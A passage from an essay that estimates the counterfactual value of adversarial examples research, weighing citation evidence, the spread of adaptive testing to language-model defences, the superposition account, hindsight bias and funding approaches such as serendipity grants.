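5. What else could the same effort have bought?

The second question usually makes the most difference. Suppose a method is worth 20 units a year to the people who use it, and that without the earlier research someone else would have found it three years later. The research deserves credit for the three extra years:

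$$20\times 3=60\ \text{units}$$

If people use the method for 25 years, its total value is 500 units, so crediting the research with all of it would overstate the contribution more than eightfold. The contribution is the same if people adopt the method slowly, provided they would have adopted it at the same pace three years later. The research should be credited with the full 500 units only if nobody would otherwise have found the method.

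The date at which someone else would have found it is always a guess, so it is better to use several dates. If three years and ten years are equally likely, the expected credit is

$$20\times\left(\tfrac12\times 3+\tfrac12\times 10\right)=130\ \text{units}$$

Answering the other questions then lowers the figure. If later tests show that half of the 60 units of benefit were illusory, and the method also does 10 units of harm, 20 units remain. If the same people could have produced 40 units by working on something else, their choice left society 20 units worse off, although the spillover was real and useful.

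Simultaneous discoveries are one of the few clues to what would have happened anyway. Arrow noted that when several people invent the same thing at about the same time, it suggests they drew on the same earlier information. Szegedy's and Biggio's groups both published gradient attacks on neural networks in 2013. If one of the groups had not done this work, the field would probably have started only a little later. A single group may therefore deserve little credit for a discovery even when the field deserves a lot.

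### Why citations are weak evidence

Researchers often use citations to show that one piece of work led to another, but people cite papers for many reasons. A citation may acknowledge a method the new work needed or just support a remark in the introduction. For example, the group that beat KataGo cited the 2019 guidelines on evaluating defences for a general remark about image classifiers, although it relied on adversarial examples research much more than that citation indicates.

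A missing citation is weak evidence that earlier research had no influence. People stop citing an idea once everyone knows it, and researchers may learn a method from a colleague or from shared code. Shared authors and similar mathematics can also make work look like a spillover when it isn't, as they do with generative adversarial networks.

It is better to look at what later researchers used. Xie's group needed PGD to make the training images for AdvProp, and Gaziv's group needed adversarially trained networks to make pictures that changed what people saw. Neither experiment would work without the borrowed part. Azoulay and colleagues also relied on links between documents, but they combined them with chance differences in funding, so their result does not depend on the links alone.

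Even a clear case of use does not prove that the earlier work was necessary for the benefit, because another tool might have done the same job. For example, networks that are robust to random noise also have recognisable gradients, so vision scientists might have reached similar results with those networks.

### Adaptive testing as a spillover

There is strong evidence that language model testers got adaptive testing from adversarial examples research rather than developing it separately. Some of them had earlier broken defences for image classifiers, and others cite that work and adapt its checks.

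It is harder to say how long language-model researchers would have taken to adopt it without the earlier work. Security specialists already assumed that the enemy knows the system, and they would surely have applied this principle to chatbots once companies began to sell them. But researchers on image classifiers took about three years, from 2017 to 2020, to make adaptive attacks a normal part of defence papers, and many of those attacks were still too weak. Researchers on language models might have needed just as long.

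Three years is probably too generous, however. As late as 2025, adaptive attacks overturned many published claims about defences for language models, so a good part of the new field had repeated the old mistake. The experience with images seems to have helped more by producing people who could correct the mistake quickly than by preventing it. If good testing is worth 20 units a year, a head start of one year would be worth 20 units and one of three years 60. The true figure is more likely to lie between these than to equal the whole value of testing language models properly.

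The method has held up well. Some checks do not apply to text, but nobody has found a good reason to test a defence only against attackers who know nothing about it. The harms are modest. Published attacks can help people who want to misuse a system, and reviewers who have seen many defences fail may reject a sound one.

The last question counts more heavily against the field. Researchers learned how to test defences from a few large re-evaluations, a checklist and some standard attacks, which took perhaps a few dozen people to produce. They also needed failed defences to learn from, but about thirty were enough. Even if adaptive testing was worth several times the effort that produced it, that wouldn't justify the hundreds of other defence papers.

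### Superposition as a spillover

Superposition is a much weaker case, partly because interpretability researchers would very probably have developed the idea without any research on attacks. Elhage's group studied it to understand how networks store features, and treated adversarial examples as one of several things it might explain. Szegedy's group made a relevant observation in 2013, that random combinations of units can be as meaningful as single ones, but interpretability researchers deserve most of the credit for superposition.

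Adversarial research deserves credit only for the narrower idea that superposition makes networks easy to fool. Researchers could not have had that idea without the field's findings about adversarial examples, which it was meant to explain, and they used the field's attacks and measurements in the toy-model experiments. But they thought of it soon after they knew about both superposition and adversarial examples, so no particular paper on defences led to it much sooner.

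It is also not yet clear that the explanation is right for real image classifiers. In Lakatos's terms, it began by accounting for known facts, such as the lower accuracy of robust networks and the transfer of attacks. No one has yet tested its most important prediction, that reducing the overlap would by itself make a real network harder to attack.

In Laudan's terms, researchers have good reason to pursue the superposition account but not yet enough reason to accept it. Pursuing it has taken few resources, since only a few small teams have worked on it. The main risk is that people rely on it too early when they design or explain a network.

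If the account has a one in five chance of leading to a method worth 60 units, its expected value is 12 units, which may well be enough to justify another experiment. But that value is a forecast, and someone defending the past decade of research should not count it as a benefit already received, because the account may fail.

### Hindsight and easy excuses

A successful outcome makes the decisions that led to it look wiser than they were. Copernicus's theory eventually proved better than its rivals, but Laudan warned that this does not make it reasonable to have accepted the theory at the start. Similarly, the later use of robust networks in neuroscience does not show that funding a defence in 2017 was a good decision. It may have been, but only for reasons the funders could have had at the time.

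Hindsight also makes research look more direct than it was. The National Academies describe how steps that later seem to form a steady advance often felt "confused, accidental, and haphazard" to the people taking them. A short history that runs from the fast gradient sign method through PGD to robust features and then to work on monkey neurons leaves out the thousands of papers that led nowhere, so the useful results seem like the natural product of the whole effort.

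A large field can also produce successes by chance. Suppose that one machine learning paper in a thousand, on any subject, happens to produce something valuable for another field. Carlini's list of nearly 14,000 papers would then contain about 14 such papers. Someone could write a long, accurate article about them without showing that adversarial examples were a better subject than any other. Showing that would require comparing the rate of successes with the rate in other fields, which nobody has done.

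Almost any failed programme could defend itself by pointing to its spillovers. A company that spends ten years on a product nobody buys will still have trained engineers, written software and learned what does not work. If its managers then say the real purpose was to train engineers, they are changing their account after the event to protect it from the facts, as Lakatos accused the Marxists of doing.

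Two habits make it harder to use spillovers as an excuse for a research failure. The first is to keep the failure on the record whatever else the work produced, because a spillover from adversarial examples research does not make image classifiers more robust. The second is to count a benefit for more when it came from something particular to the field. Any demanding technical subject would have trained capable researchers, so the later careers of Carlini and Tramèr are weak evidence for the value of this field. The next-class experiment is better evidence, because no one could have run it without a method for finding small perturbations that change a network's answer.

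Past spillovers are also a poor argument for continuing the same kind of research. They may justify the work a field has already done even if the next hundred papers of the same sort would add almost nothing. People who cite the field's spillovers in support of more defence papers should explain why they expect those papers to produce more of them.

### What a funder could have foreseen

Some of the benefits were foreseeable, at least in outline. The papers of 2013 and 2014 already presented adversarial examples as a way to learn what networks do and to reduce their errors on ordinary data, so a funder could reasonably have hoped for either. Early work on aircraft collision avoidance made it easy to expect that verification would be used for controllers. Anyone who knew the history of cryptography could also have predicted that the field would need people to test its defences by trying to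 break them, and that those tests would be useful for other systems under attack.

Other benefits would have been almost impossible to name in advance. Before Tsipras and colleagues looked at the gradients of robust networks in 2018, people had little reason to think that adversarial training would help generate images or control neurons in a monkey. These cases fit Nelson's point that people cannot assign odds to a path they have not imagined. But a funder who noticed the 2018 result quickly, which is easier than predicting it, could have paid someone to explore where it might lead.

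Arrow advised handling this kind of uncertainty by starting with a wide variety of studies and gradually dropping the less promising ones as information comes in. This partly answers Feyerabend's objection, because a funder can shrink a programme's budget as its results get worse, without setting a date on which it officially fails. For defences, that might have meant funding many different ideas in 2017, fewer after the first re-evaluations, and by 2021 only those that differed clearly from adversarial training or came with a proof. The money saved could have gone to following up surprising results.

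A few funders now deliberately support follow-up work on unexpected findings. The LEO Foundation (2025), a Danish funder of skin research, has run a Serendipity programme since 2023 for grant holders who get unexpected results or form new ideas outside their original project. One of its 2025 grants will fund a study of a newly observed signalling process in Hailey-Hailey disease, a rare skin condition. The programme awards money after the result or idea appears, so the foundation doesn't have to predict where the next one will come from.

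Rules about existing grants also matter. Josie Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for the 2025 paper *Why researchers change direction*. Almost all mentioned serendipity, and several said it had come from a failure. One compared some funders to trains, which can reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Researchers who had changed course often said their funding gave them some protected room to do so. Twenty-one interviews cannot show that flexible grants produce better research, and Coburn suggests that funders run an experiment comparing flexible grants with ordinary ones.

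Flexibility also has drawbacks. In the European Research Council article *Looking for one thing*, Yaqub said it was good that some funders would have overlooked or discouraged a lucky discovery, because it is sometimes important to keep to the goal. He favoured a mixture of flexibility and focus. Adversarial examples research illustrates why. Its precise goal gave people a shared target and made their failures visible, and several of the most useful by-products came from investigating those failures. A funder who let researchers pursue anything from the start might have received fewer surprises. But a funder who insisted on robust accuracy alone would have had no reason to pay for the experiments that explained why it was so hard to raise.
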